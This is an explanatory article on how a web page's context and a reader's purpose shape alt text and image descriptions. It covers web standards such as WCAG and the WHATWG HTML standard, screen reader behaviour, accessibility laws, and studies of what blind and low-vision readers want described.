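# Context-dependent image descriptions: how the page and the reader's purpose decide what alt text should say

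## Images, alt text and the page around them

Alt text, short for alternative text, is the text that a web author stores with an image, mainly for blind and low-vision readers, whom research papers often call BLV readers. A screen reader, a program that turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille, presents this text in place of the image. An image description is any text meant to replace an image for someone who cannot see it, and alt text is its usual short form on the web.

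What a reader needs to know about a photograph depends on why it is on the page and what the reader came to the page to do. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) sum up several earlier studies with blind readers as showing that one-size-fits-all descriptions do not meet these readers' needs.

### What the listener hears

An image is added to a web page with a line of HTML, the markup language of the web. The line contains the address of the image file and, if the author has supplied one, an alt attribute: `<img src="park.jpg" alt="A gazebo in a park">`. Sighted visitors rarely see the alt text because browsers display it only when the image fails to load. Rijo recounts in *Explaining alt text* (2026) that Marc Andreessen proposed the image tag in February 1993, while building the Mosaic browser, and that a draft of the HTML specification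 listed the alt attribute by June. At that time, the attribute served people with text-only browsers.

When a page loads, the browser builds a structured copy of it, called the accessibility tree, for assistive software. The alt text becomes the image's name in that tree. When a screen reader reaches the image, it announces an image and then speaks the name or sends it to a braille display. For the line of markup above, a listener would hear a word such as "graphic" or "image", followed by "A gazebo in a park".

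An author can also include the attribute but leave it empty (`alt=""`). By convention, this marks the image as decorative, and the screen reader skips it. The listener does not learn that there was an image, which is fine for an ornamental border but a loss for a photograph that the article discusses.

If the attribute is missing, the result depends on the software. It may fall back on the file name, according to Rijo. Knowbility's *an alt text primer* says screen readers typically announce just the word "image". In *screen reader behavior on alt-less images*, a 2012 post to a mailing list for web developers, Gillenwater wrote that two Windows screen readers, JAWS and NVDA, skip such an image and that Apple's VoiceOver reads out the file name, but asked other members for corrections. These observations are years apart and the programs have changed in between, so none of them is a safe general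 rule. None of these sources reports a good outcome, though. PowerMapper's *img without alt Screen reader compatibility* (2022) recorded problems in 74 combinations of screen reader and browser. The image file in that test was named 1234.png, so hearing the file name would not have told a listener what the image showed.

Most people who hear alt text are experienced screen reader users. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) reports 1,780 valid responses from July and August 2026. WebAIM, an accessibility research group in Utah, did not control the sample, which may not represent all users. JAWS was the main desktop screen reader for 55.0% of respondents, NVDA for 32.9% and VoiceOver for 6.5%, and 91.8% also used a screen reader on a phone or tablet. To find something on a long page, 67.8% said they first move through the headings, and only 9.7% said they first read through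 the page. A listener may therefore reach an image having heard little of the text above it.

Most of these listeners cannot check a description against the photograph the way a sighted reader can. Some people with low vision can do this in part, but a blind listener has only the description, and a wrong one sounds as fluent as a right one. Kreiss and colleagues treated the ratings of blind and low-vision participants as their main evidence of what such readers need, but also recruited sighted participants, partly because someone had to judge whether each description was true of its image.

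A listener can check a description indirectly, by comparing it with the article or asking a sighted friend if one is available. Increasingly, listeners can also use AI. In the WebAIM survey, 60.1% of respondents commonly use it to generate image descriptions, and 49.7% use it for in-depth description or analysis of complex images. A second description is often useful, but the listener can't check it against the picture either, and two descriptions can agree and both be wrong. Omissions are harder to catch than errors. For example, nothing in "A gazebo in a park" suggests that a sculpture stands in front of the gazebo.

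### How many images have alt text

The standard count of images without alt text comes from the WebAIM Million, an automated scan that WebAIM runs every February on the home pages of the million most popular websites. The share of images with no alt text fell from 18.5% in 2025 (WebAIM, 2025) to 16.2% in 2026, a figure from the scan quoted by SEOJuice, a vendor of search-optimization software. Over the same period, the average number of images per home page rose from 58.6 to 66.6, the latter figure reported by Lancaster and Cutmore (2026) in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*. The average home page therefore had about eleven images without alt text in both years.

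*Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (McSaveney, 2026) reports that 53.1% of home pages have at least one such image. This larger figure circulates more widely and is easy to misread as a share of images.

Both figures measure only whether the attribute exists. Wissiak explains in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* that the scan does not count an empty attribute as missing, because it marks the image as decorative. Of the images that had alt text in 2026, 10.8% had questionable or repetitive text, such as the word "graphic", a file name, or a copy of the adjacent text. Lancaster and Cutmore add these to the images with missing alt text and get a total of more than one image in four. That total is a lower bound on images with unsuitable alt text, because a program can recognize a file name used as alt text but will pass a fluent, accurate sentence that suits a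 different page. WebAIM warns that a page with no detected errors is not necessarily accessible.

Popular home pages are also among the better-maintained parts of the web. Kreiss and colleagues collected earlier estimates that put alt text coverage at about 72% on frequently visited sites, less than 6% on English-language Wikipedia and 0.1% on English-language Twitter. Those estimates are several years old and the levels may well have changed, but the spread shows that a single percentage is a poor summary of the web as a whole. SEOJuice crawled its own corpus of sites and found no alt text on 30.6% of the images, almost twice the WebAIM share.

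### Descriptions and captions

*Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) estimated, from a random sample of 10,000 articles in 2020, that about 91% of images in English Wikipedia had a caption and only 6% had alt text. Some of that alt text was only the words "alt text" or "Image". Screen readers read captions aloud like any other page text, so blind readers can already hear something about most of these images. This raises the question of what they miss when an image has a caption but no alt text.

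A photograph in the Wikipedia article on bananas shows how alt text and captions serve different purposes. It appears beside a passage on the export trade, which Cavendish bananas came to dominate after a fungal disease made the previous mass-market variety unprofitable. The alt text is "Grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas", and the caption is "Cavendish bananas are the main commercial banana cultivars sold in the world market." If the two were swapped, the caption would tell sighted readers only what they could already see. Blind readers who had only the sentence about Cavendish bananas would learn something about the banana trade but not what the picture showed.

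A description replaces an image for a reader who does not have it, while the writer of a caption assumes the reader can see the image and adds what they could not learn by looking. The vocabulary reflects this difference. Across the Wikipedia images that Kreiss and colleagues gathered for *Concadia*, descriptions contained more adjectives and nouns, with frequent pairs such as "white shirt" and "dark hair", while captions contained more proper names, such as "San Francisco". An image's description and caption were still more similar in meaning than a description and a caption paired at random.

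The authors think even the plain alt text for the bananas reflects the article, because its mention of the grocery store fits the commercial theme. They may be right, but the photograph does show a grocery store, and someone who had never seen the article might have mentioned it too. This one example therefore cannot show whether the article influenced the alt text.

Machine learning researchers have long blurred this distinction by using "image captioning" to mean generating any text from an image, so a "captioning model" often produces what an accessibility specialist would call descriptions.

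### One photograph, two articles

The same description can work as a replacement for an image on one page and fail on another. Kreiss and colleagues' 2022 paper on context uses a photograph of a gazebo in the middle of a park, with a sculpture on a pedestal nearer the camera. For the Wikipedia article on gazebos, the description begins "A freestanding, open, hexagonal gazebo with a dome-like roof" and then places it in an idyllic park. This suits the article because readers who want to know what gazebos are like can learn the shape, the open sides and the form of the roof.

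If the same photograph and description are used in the article on sculpture, the description is still accurate, but a blind reader gets almost nothing from it. A sighted reader would look past the gazebo to the figure on the pedestal because the article is about sculpture. A blind reader hears about a roof and might conclude that an editor chose the wrong picture, or that the gazebo counts as a sculpture, and cannot tell which from the description.

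Both pages in this example are encyclopedia articles with the same layout and much the same readership, and only the topic differs. The experiment in the same paper used pairings of this sort throughout. For example, it paired one photograph of a church with the opening paragraphs of the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. A good description for the article on roofs would dwell on the church's roof, which a good description for the article on the cross could skip.

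The *context* of an image is the text, layout and type of page around it, and the image's role there. The reader's *purpose* is what they are trying to learn or do when they encounter the image. Context and purpose usually go together, but two people reading the same page can have different purposes. One reader of the article on sculpture may be studying the subject, while another wonders whether that park would be worth a visit. *Salience* is the prominence that a description gives to a detail by mentioning it, placing it early or describing it at length. In the sentence about the gazebo, the gazebo comes first and is described with four features, while the sculpture has no salience. "A sculpture on a pedestal in a park, with a gazebo behind it" would be equally true of the photograph but would make the sculpture more salient than the gazebo.

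A *context-free description* is one that a person or a program produces from the image alone. A *context-aware description* is produced from the image and its context. The sentence about the gazebo is context-aware because its writer had a particular article in mind. It became a problem when it was used with a different article, as can happen whenever a site stores one alt text with a picture and reuses it wherever the picture appears. The writer of a context-free description of the park sees a gazebo, a sculpture and some greenery and has to guess which of them matters.

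Software now does much of that guessing. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It converts both inputs into numbers, then generates its output one word or part of a word at a time, using patterns learned from a very large number of examples.

The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) objects that AI models do not know what is relevant or functionally important in an image. The objection holds for a model that receives only the photograph of the park, as it would for a person given only the photograph, because nothing in it indicates which article it belongs to. But these models also accept text, so a developer can supply the article along with the photograph, and the model could then use the word "sculpture" in the article's title.

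## How web standards tie the text to the image's role

A person writing alt text for a web page already has the article in front of them, and the standards for web authors call for using it. The best known of these standards is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's technical standards. WCAG's testable requirements, called success criteria, have three levels, from A (the most basic) to AAA. Success criterion 1.1.1, at Level A, covers images.

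### Equivalent purpose

Criterion 1.1.1 requires an image to have "a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose". An image's purpose depends on the page it appears on, so an author cannot meet this requirement by studying the image alone. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, the official explanation of the criterion, gives the example of an image of the world that two sites use as a link. The alt text is "International Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university site. Neither mentions the globe, which a blind visitor does not need to know about to decide whether to follow the link.

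Another example is a photograph of two world leaders shaking hands. In a news story about a summit, the alt text names the leaders and says they are shaking hands. On a website about the subtleties of diplomatic relations, the alt text adds the date, and a longer description covers the room, the leaders' expressions and the other people present. The second site includes these details because its readers, unlike those of the news story, are studying how such meetings work.

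The criterion has six exceptions, most of which require less of the text. A control, such as an image that works as a button, needs a name that describes its purpose. The text must at least identify audio and video, tests that would be invalid in text form, and works that mainly offer a sensory experience, such as paintings. For a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software, the text must explain the puzzle's purpose, and the site must also offer a version that uses another sense. Assistive software must be able to ignore pure decoration.

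### The decision tree

W3C also publishes a decision tree for alt text, a short, ordered series of questions. Schöler's *How to write a good image alt text* lists four questions. Wired Impact's *How to Choose Your Image Alt Text* (2024) and a guide from AUCD, a US network of university disability centers, supply many of the answers.

1. Does the image contain text? If the same words appear nearby as real text, or the lettering is only a visual effect, the alt attribute should be empty. If the words appear nowhere else, the alt text should repeat them. If the lettering works as an icon, the alt text should give its function.
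2. Is the image in a link or button that would be hard to understand without it? If so, the alt text should say where the link goes or what the button does.
3. Does the image contribute meaning to the page? A simple photograph needs a brief description that conveys the meaning. A graph needs brief alt text, with the full information elsewhere on the page. If nearby text already gives the content, the attribute should be empty.
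4. Is the image purely decorative, or not intended for users? Then the attribute should be empty.

An author who still has no answer can go to W3C's longer tutorial on images.

The tree leads to different answers for the photograph of the gazebo and the sculpture, depending on how a page uses it. If a city website used it as the only content of a link to a list of parks, question 2 would apply, and "City parks" would be enough. In the encyclopedia article on sculpture, the author would go on to question 3 and write a description. If the city used the same picture only to decorate the top of a page of opening hours, the alt attribute should be empty.

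Context therefore determines both whether to describe an image and what to say about it. The decision tree in University of Minnesota Duluth's *Long Description* follows this order. The author first decides whether the image is decorative or informative, and only then chooses a kind of text, such as a name for a picture or the destination for a link. W3C explains that text on a decorative image distracts listeners from the content, while a decorative image without any marking leaves them wondering what they missed.

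### Cases in the HTML standard

The HTML *Living Standard*, maintained by WHATWG, a group led by browser makers, sets the rules for the alt attribute itself. Its general rule is that a page should still mean the same thing if alt text took the place of all its images. It suggests that authors imagine reading the page to someone over the phone without mentioning that there is an image. Whatever they would say in place of the image is a good start for the alt text.

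WHATWG says that alt text "is a replacement for the image, not a description of the image", using "description" more narrowly than accessibility researchers do. In its example, a text adventure places the player in a field west of a house, shows a picture of the house and then mentions a mailbox. WHATWG accepts "The house is white, with a boarded front door." as alt text but rejects "A white house, with a boarded front door." Both give the same visual facts, and WHATWG rejects the second only because the phrase interrupts the prose. It does not apply this rule consistently, and its own alt text for an inkblot begins with the phrase "A shape with left-right symmetry".

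For a link or button that contains only images, the alt text must "convey the purpose of the link or button", because a screen reader has nothing else to announce there, except perhaps a file name or an address. WebAIM's *Alternative Text* gives the example of a small PDF icon inside a link that already reads "Download the employment application". The icon needs only the alt text "PDF", because the link's words don't mention the format. If the icon were the whole link, its alt text would have to be "Download the employment application in PDF format". If it were just "PDF format", someone moving from link to link on a page with many such icons would hear the same phrase over and over.

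When an image repeats nearby text, the WHATWG HTML standard requires an empty alt attribute. Its example is a flowchart below a paragraph that describes the same steps. Without that paragraph, the alt text would have to describe the steps. If the flowchart had a caption, the alt text would have to describe them even with the paragraph there, because a screen reader would otherwise skip the image but still read its caption.

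A decorative image can still be relevant to the page. The WHATWG HTML standard uses an empty alt attribute for a painting inspired by Tennyson's "The Lady of Shalott" on a page that reproduces the poem, because the text does not discuss the painting. This rule is harsh on screen reader users who would have liked to hear about the painting, because they never learn that it is there. The same image would be the main content of a page about the painter.

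The text for a complex image should give the information in the image, not just a label. WHATWG calls "sales graph" inadequate for a graph of sales and puts the growth figure for each year in the alt text. In *Understanding SC 1.1.1*, W3C prefers a short label for a bar chart, plus a longer description of the trends and, where practical, a table of the data. Both bodies want listeners to get the information, but they differ on where to put it.

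A company logo can fall under several of these rules. When it is the heading of the company's page, it stands for the company, so the text is the company's name. It needs no text when it appears beside the name in a sentence or decorates a news story about the company. When an opinion piece mocks the logo's design, WHATWG's alt text describes "a green circle with a green question mark centered inside it", because a listener can't follow the joke without knowing what the logo looks like.

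### One portrait on several pages

WebAIM applies similar reasoning to a photograph of the astronaut Ellen Ochoa. In the first example, the photograph appears above a sentence that calls her a role model as the first Hispanic woman in space and later the first Hispanic director of the Johnson Space Center. WebAIM recommends the alt text "Astronaut Ellen Ochoa". It includes "astronaut" because her clothing shows that she is one and the sentence is about her career. It rejects "Image of Ellen Ochoa, Astronaut" because screen readers already announce images. It also rejects "Ellen Ochoa, the first Hispanic woman to go into space" because the picture doesn't show that fact and the sentence already states it.

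Although the sentence also gives her name, WebAIM does not leave the alt attribute empty, because it reasons that sighted visitors can tell from the image who she is. That is true only of visitors who recognize her or can read a name on her clothing. Others see a woman dressed as an astronaut and learn her name from the page.

On the second page, the words "Ellen Ochoa, Astronaut" appear directly under the photograph, and WebAIM recommends an empty alt attribute because alt text would only repeat them. On the third page, the photograph also links to her Wikipedia entry, and the words are below it, outside the link. The alt text is again "Astronaut Ellen Ochoa", this time because the link needs a name. A listener hears her name twice, which WebAIM accepts so that the link makes sense by itself. If the author moves the words inside the link, they serve as its name, and the alt attribute can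 be empty again.

None of these pages calls for a visual description, but an article about what astronauts wear would. There, the color and parts of Ochoa's clothing would matter more than her name. The photograph has another role on WebAIM's own page, which is about alt text, not Ochoa. WebAIM explains that it gave most images there the alt text "example image".

WebAIM's second answer is hard to reconcile with the HTML standard. WHATWG requires alt text for an image whose caption gives its title, so that listeners know what the caption refers to. WebAIM's words under the photograph look very much like such a caption. For a portrait in a biography of Isaac Asimov, WHATWG gives alt text that describes his dark hair, tall forehead and glasses, and it discourages "A photo of Isaac Asimov". An author who followed WHATWG might therefore describe Ochoa's appearance, while WebAIM would have the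 screen reader skip her photograph. Both bodies treat context as decisive but reach different answers for similar portraits.

### What the rules leave open

The standards have long told authors to start from context. A W3C draft (2010) advised them to ask what an image is for, because every image has a reason for being on the page. Former W3C advice, preserved in HTML5 Accessibility's *old alt text advice* (2024), asks them to "carefully consider the context in which the image appears" and the image's function there. Neither passage gives a method for ranking visual details, and neither does the decision tree. For the photograph in the sculpture article, the tree calls for a brief description that conveys the meaning, but it does not help the author choose between the figure's pose, material and size, or decide whether to mention the gazebo.

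WHATWG comes closest to giving a method in its example of a president who has written to voters before a referendum, admitting that the country is divided. Her photograph needs alt text if it influences how a reader interprets the prose. The color of her hair does not, so a picture of just her face may need no text. If she looks sad or happy, her expression changes what her admission seems to mean, and the alt text should describe it.

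This test is useful because it ties a visual detail to a difference in what the reader would understand. But when WHATWG adds a caption to the same photograph, its sample alt text mentions her high forehead and dark hair, the kind of details it had just dismissed as uninteresting. The caption creates a need for some alt text, but the test does not tell the author what to write. The test also fits news prose better than a catalog or photo gallery, which may have little prose to interpret.

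Advice to keep alt text short can also conflict with advice to fit it to the image's purpose. WebAIM asks for text that is as succinct as accuracy allows, typically a few words and rarely a short sentence or two, although blind readers in several studies have preferred longer descriptions than guidelines recommend. WHATWG's example for a screenshot in a gallery runs to about a hundred words, covering the menus, the icons and the clock, because the screenshot is the content of that page. A word limit that suits the link to a newspaper's home page would be too short for the gallery, so "succinct" is better read as leaving out whatever the page doesn't need.

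Many guides also ask authors to report what is visible without interpreting it, because a blind listener cannot check an author's reading of a face. Yet "The President is sad." is an interpretation, and on WHATWG's page it is the point of the picture. An author could write instead that she is frowning, but the listener may then infer something other than sadness. Objectivity conflicts less with writing for the page's purpose if purpose determines which details to include and objectivity determines how to word them. On a page about Ochoa's achievements, an author would then have reason to mention her astronaut's clothing, but not to describe her achievements as if the photograph showed them.

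### Legal duties, checkers and media libraries

Laws in the United States and the European Union make these rules binding on many websites. Under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a federal rule of April 2024 requires state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA, which includes Level A. The Department of Justice's *Extension of compliance dates for nondiscrimination on the basis of disability* (2026) moved the deadline to April 26, 2027, for governments with populations of 50,000 or more, and to April 26, 2028, for smaller ones and special districts. The National Federation of the Blind sued over the delay, and *Title II Accessibility*, a guide for lawyers, reports that the case was still pending on November 10, 2026. The guide adds that the ADA's general duty to provide access already applies. In the EU, the Web Accessibility Directive covers public-sector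 websites and apps, and the European Accessibility Act covers many private products and services. The Act became enforceable on June 28, 2025, with a transition until June 2030 for services already in use (West, *One Year of the EAA*, 2026). Wilson's *EAA* (2026) reports that a French court gave the retailer Carrefour six months to comply, although the company argued that it already met 71% of France's national standard. Wilson also writes that the Act moved from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2 in September 2026, but Antonucci Rezende's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* (2026) and Luken's *EN 301 549 v4.1.1 is final!* (2026) describe that change as incomplete until the EU cites the new technical standard in its Official Journal. The disagreement doesn't affect alt text, because criterion 1.1.1 has the same wording in both versions.

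Organizations with thousands of pages tend to look for violations with automated checkers. Like the WebAIM Million scan, these checkers read the markup, so they can also detect an empty alt attribute on an image that is the only content of a link. In other cases, whether alt text is suitable depends on the picture, the page and the reason for putting them together. The same image tag with an empty alt attribute could appear on both of WebAIM's first two Ochoa pages, and it would be wrong on one and right on the other.

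The test procedure in AAACT's *1.1.1 Non-text content*, from a Canadian government accessibility program, uses a tool to find the alt texts and a person to verify that they are appropriate and that decorative images have an empty alt attribute. WHATWG warns that automated checkers "cannot distinguish phony alternative text from correct alternative text" and could lead authoring software to fill gaps with invented text. To prevent this, it lets such software mark images it could not obtain alt text for, and checkers do not report the missing attribute on those images as an error.

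Researchers have trained models to identify decorative images, and a checker with a vision-language model could compare alt text with both the image and the page. It would still need a definition of suitable alt text, which the standards largely leave to the author's judgment.

Publishing software can discourage editors from making that judgment. Many content management systems store each picture in a media library with a single alt text, which they fill in whenever an editor inserts the picture. This saves effort and prevents many missing attributes. But if a university stored its globe picture with the alt text "International Campuses", the same text would appear when an editor used the globe to link to advice on student travel. A neutral text such as "Globe" would be wrong for both links. The editor may be able to change the text for one page, but has little reason to check a field that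 is already filled in.

W3C lists changing an image without updating its alt text as a failure. It does not list moving an image to a new page and keeping the old text, though this can break the general requirement just as badly. A media library could reduce the problem by treating the stored text as a draft and prompting editors to state the image's purpose on the page each time they insert it.

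## What blind and low-vision readers want on different pages

The examples in the web standards show what experts think a listener needs. Several research teams have asked blind and low-vision people what they want, using interviews, writing sessions with a sighted partner and a rating experiment. Participants wanted different things on different pages, but it is less clear how much of that difference comes from the page and how much from the pictures that kind of page tends to have.

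### Seven kinds of site

Stangl, Morris and Gurari interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people in the United States, aged 18 to 67, for *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020). In sessions of up to two hours, participants answered questions and discussed the images on three to five websites, apps or documents they opened on their phones. The researchers sorted the answers by the source of the image: news, social networks, shopping, employers' websites, online dating, office software and electronic publications.

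On news sites, participants wanted to know why an image was there. One pointed out that photographers may take 1,500 pictures of a protest and the website uses two, and asked, "Why did those two pictures get chosen?" The other details they wanted depended on the story. Another said it is sometimes enough to know that a group of people are sitting on a bus, but at other times a reader needs to know that they are in tears.

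On social networks, participants asked mostly about people: who they were, what they were doing and what their facial expressions were. They wanted more detail about people they knew. One woman said that if a friend was showing off an engagement ring, she would want to know whether it was a princess cut. Another participant complained that Facebook's automatic labels at the time told her only that a picture contained a person, shoes and trees, which left her wondering whether the person was wearing anything besides shoes. The paper's title comes from her complaint.

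Shoppers wanted the color of a garment first, then its cut, sleeve length and fastenings, and how it fitted the model. One participant buying an ottoman on Amazon had to search the customer comments until she found a description of what it looked like. On employers' websites, people wanted to know whether the staff looked miserable, whether the board was racially diverse and whether the office was cluttered.

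For dating sites, participants listed hair, body type and tattoos, among other things. None of the 28 had ever visited one, so these answers are guesses about what they would want. The answers on electronic publications had little detail. The researchers suggest that participants may have been tired, because this source always came last.

Stangl and colleagues summarized the answers in a table with 34 rows of details, marking a source if at least one participant wanted that detail there. Only text in the image, the people present in a scene and the names of objects have marks for all seven sources. Eight rows, including hair color, tattoos, lighting and damage to an object, have a mark for just one. A mark may reflect only one person's answer, so the table shows which details participants wanted but not how many wanted each one. The researchers also collected numerical ratings but did not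 report them, because the same middling score meant indifference for one participant and an ethical dilemma for another.

The interviews don't separate the effect of the site from the effect of the picture, because different sites show different pictures. A shop typically shows one product on a plain background, while a newspaper may show a crowd. Someone who asks about sleeves in the shop and actions in the newspaper may be responding to the picture as much as to the site. In Microsoft's *Alt text that informs*, a blog post about the study, Stangl says that people want different content for the same image depending on where they find it. The interviews make that plausible, but participants were talking about whatever images each site had.

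### The same images in five scenarios

A second study dealt with this problem by keeping the pictures the same. In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions to Satisfy the Information Wants*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) again interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people. They defined a scenario as a source combined with an information goal, such as a travel site and planning a trip. They asked each person what descriptions of the same five images should contain in each of five scenarios, which gave 25 answers per person and 700 in all.

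| Scenario | What participants asked about most |
|---|---|
| Learning about working conditions from a news site | What people were doing and what the workplace was like |
| Buying a gift from a shopping site | Details of clothing, furniture and food |
| Finding out on social media what a friend has been doing | Why the friend posted the picture and how the people in it were related |
| Planning a trip on a travel site | Geography and landscape |
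| Sharing a photograph of one's own | Which place it showed and what people were doing |

The pictures did not change, so they cannot have caused these differences. The study is therefore better evidence than the first one that a description should depend on where and why someone encounters an image.

Participants also wanted some details in every scenario, such as people's names or identities, their gender and style of clothing, the type and name of the place, the scenery, and what was going on. Stangl and colleagues call this common content a minimum viable description. Height, posture and hair color mattered in only one scenario. Whether participants wanted to know a person's profession or race, or the style of a building, also depended on the scenario.

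The two studies agree on hair color, which participants in the first wanted on only one kind of site. They disagree about clothing, which is marked for only three of the seven sources in the 2020 table, while participants in 2021 wanted to know its style everywhere. The place of facial expression is also unclear. Kreiss and colleagues, citing the 2021 study, include it among the details people want across contexts, but one summary of the findings omits it. The core of the minimum description (who, where and what is happening) seems fairly secure, but it is less certain which other details belong in it.

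A media library could store that core as a draft for editors to adapt, but alt text covering all of it would often be longer than the few words WebAIM recommends.

Each scenario changes both the source and the goal, so the study cannot separate the effect of being on a shopping site from the effect of wanting to buy a gift. Participants also heard about the same five pictures repeatedly, in a new scenario each time, which may have encouraged them to look for something different to say.

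### Questions to a sighted partner

When people say what they want from image descriptions in general, they may leave out things they would ask about a particular picture. Muehlbradt and Kane (2022) recorded such questions in *What's in an ALT Tag?* Six blind people each brought a sighted friend, spouse or roommate, and each pair wrote descriptions together for up to 15 photographs. The researchers gave each set of five a purpose: fashion photographs for a clothing company's catalog, buildings for a blind friend seeking ideas for a new house, and travel photographs for a friend's album of her trip to Ireland.

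The pairs produced 72 descriptions averaging 45 words. They used color words 126 times for the fashion photographs, 54 for the buildings and 33 for the album. Words for shape and size were most common for the buildings, while words for position, such as "behind", were most common for the album. Average length varied much less, from 39 to 50 words.

The blind partners asked 198 questions. More than a third were about an attribute of something in the picture, such as the color of a hat or the size of an egg. Another 18% were about composition, such as whether the picture was a close-up, 11% about whether things looked attractive, and 9% about emotion ("Is it a happy picture?"). Some sighted partners learned from this feedback. After one blind man asked about the color of some clothes, his partner began to include colors without being asked. Another blind man left out the fabrics and textures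 his wife had mentioned when he dictated the album descriptions, and she stopped mentioning them.

*Context VQA* (2023), a paper about systems that answer questions about images, cites these conversations as a sign that context affects what blind people ask. The conversations fit that view but don't establish it, because each purpose was paired with different photographs. Fashion photographs would probably prompt more color words than photographs of buildings, whatever the purpose. The sighted partners also produced 69% of the text, so the word counts partly reflect what sighted people thought worth mentioning.

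The second half of the session raises some doubt about how strongly the stated purpose guided the pairs. Muehlbradt and Kane asked them to shorten their descriptions by about half. For the buildings, the pairs dropped details such as door handles and types of pillar, which someone planning a house might well want. For the catalog, they often cut hats, sunglasses and purses. When they had to be brief, the pairs seem to have defaulted to describing the gist of the picture.

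### Ratings inside Wikipedia articles

Kreiss and colleagues kept the type of site constant and changed only the topic. They paired each of 18 photographs with the opening paragraphs of three Wikipedia articles, drawn from a set of 17, for a total of 54 combinations. One photograph showed a soccer team. According to *Creating a More Accessible Internet* (2022), Stanford HAI's summary of the research, the photograph's description should cover teamwork in an article about cooperation, the players' hair in an article about hairstyles, and the stadium's ads in an article about stadium advertising.

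The team first hired 74 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to write descriptions, and excluded seven of them. The writers saw each photograph in its article and described it for someone who could not see it. Their description then replaced the photograph on the page, and they could revise it. The instructions did not say which details to include, so any influence of context came from the article itself. This produced 272 descriptions, averaging 25 words.

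Sixteen blind and low-vision people then rated 68 of these descriptions, with four people rating each one. They read the article and the description and answered five questions on five-point scales:

- *Overall*: how good was the description?
- *Imaginability*: how well did it help the participant imagine the image?
- *Relevance*: how well did it capture relevant information?
- *Irrelevance*: how much extra, irrelevant information did it add?
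- *Fit*: how well did the image seem to fit the article?

To find out what made a description good overall, Kreiss and colleagues used a regression, which estimates how strongly each answer predicts the overall rating when the other answers stay the same. After putting the answers on a common scale, they obtained roughly this relationship:

overall = 0.42 × imaginability + 0.44 × relevance + a term for irrelevance

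The model also allowed for differences in how high participants tended to rate, and for differences in description quality that the questions didn't measure. The standard errors were 0.06 for imaginability and 0.05 for relevance, so both effects are clearly different from zero, but the gap between them is too small to show which is larger.

The second coefficient, for relevance, is the evidence that context matters. When two descriptions were equally easy to imagine, the one that participants judged more relevant to the article tended to get a higher overall rating, and relevance counted about as much as imaginability. A listener who has just read about roofs may form an equally clear image of a church from two descriptions and still prefer the one that says what the roof is like.

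This inference holds only if participants took "relevant" to mean relevant to the article. They had just read it, so most probably did, but some may have meant whatever seemed important in the scene. Each participant also gave both ratings within minutes of each other, and someone who likes a description may rate it higher on every question. Participants rated each description only in the article it was written for, so the experiment did not measure how far the gazebo description's rating would fall in the article on sculpture. Moving descriptions between articles would test the effect of context more directly.

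Fifty-nine sighted people rated the same descriptions, first without the photograph and then with it. In their ratings, too, both relevance and imaginability predicted overall quality. Their average scores correlated with those of the blind and low-vision group at about 0.5 for overall quality and above 0.6 for relevance, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Stanford HAI reports that Kreiss sees this correlation as useful for developers, who need more ratings than the small blind and low-vision population can provide. But a correlation of 0.5 leaves a lot of disagreement, and a developer who relied on sighted ratings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about description length.

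### Longer descriptions

Blind and low-vision participants tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings, while sighted participants' ratings were unrelated to length. Kreiss and colleagues point out that this conflicts with popular guidelines favoring short alt text, and they suggest that the guidelines may rest on sighted people's intuitions.

Length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in ratings from blind and low-vision readers, a modest influence. Even the longest description, at 541 characters or about ninety words, was fairly short compared with what software can now produce. The result is a good reason to reject a limit of a few words for an encyclopedia photograph, but it doesn't show whether anyone wants three paragraphs.

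Longer descriptions may have scored higher only because they usually contain more information. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) separates length from information by comparing descriptions of equal length that convey different amounts. People reliably preferred the more specific descriptions, regardless of length. If that holds for screen reader users, a writer should add words only for details that distinguish the image from similar ones.

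When the pairs of blind and sighted partners in Muehlbradt and Kane's study shortened their descriptions, the sighted partners were generally more reluctant to remove content. Most sighted partners thought the short versions were worse, while some blind partners thought the short and long versions complemented each other, with the short one serving as alt text. The sighted partners may have been attached to the text because they had written most of it. Still, the session gives little support to the idea that blind people always want more words than sighted people do.

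The preferred length probably also depends on the setting. Kreiss told Stanford HAI that the length result surprised her and that context might matter, with figures in scientific papers perhaps deserving longer descriptions. Her participants were also paid to listen to every description to the end. For someone skimming a page, a long description wastes time if the image turns out not to matter.

### Disagreement and other limits

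The samples are small, with 28 people in each of the Stangl studies, six pairs in Muehlbradt and Kane's and 16 raters in the Wikipedia experiment. Few participants had low vision: seven of the 28 in the 2020 interviews, one of the 16 raters and none of the six blind partners. Someone who can make out a figure on a pedestal but not its material may want different help from someone who sees nothing. These studies provide little evidence about such differences, although researchers routinely apply their results to blind and low-vision readers as one group.

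Readers also disagree about what they want on the same kind of page. In the 2020 interviews by Stangl and colleagues, one woman said of news images that she no longer had time for details such as a bird flying overhead. Another wanted as many details as possible almost everywhere and would "rather be on sensory overload". Some participants wanted descriptions to mention race when a story concerned social justice, some wanted it mentioned whenever a sighted reader could see it, and others doubted that anyone could tell a person's race from a picture. In Muehlbradt and Kane's study, some pairs kept an American-flag headband in the short description of a fashion photograph, while others cut it.

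The regression in the Wikipedia experiment doesn't show this kind of variation. It accounts for some participants rating more generously than others, but it gives relevance the same weight for everyone. The coefficient of 0.44 is an average, so some participants may have cared much more about relevance than others.

Accounts of the research conflict on whether blind readers want opinions. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) summarizes the 2021 scenario study as finding that people rarely wanted subjective details. According to Stanford HAI, Kreiss says that users tend to prefer descriptions that are subjective and suited to the context, so a cute dog may need to be called cute. The answer may depend partly on who is describing the image, since an anonymous author of alt text is in a weaker position to offer opinions than someone the reader knows. The blind partners who asked whether a shirt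 was ugly were asking a friend or spouse whose taste they knew. In the 2020 interviews, one man did not want a third party telling him that someone was handsome, but participants were more inclined to ask a describer they knew for such judgments.

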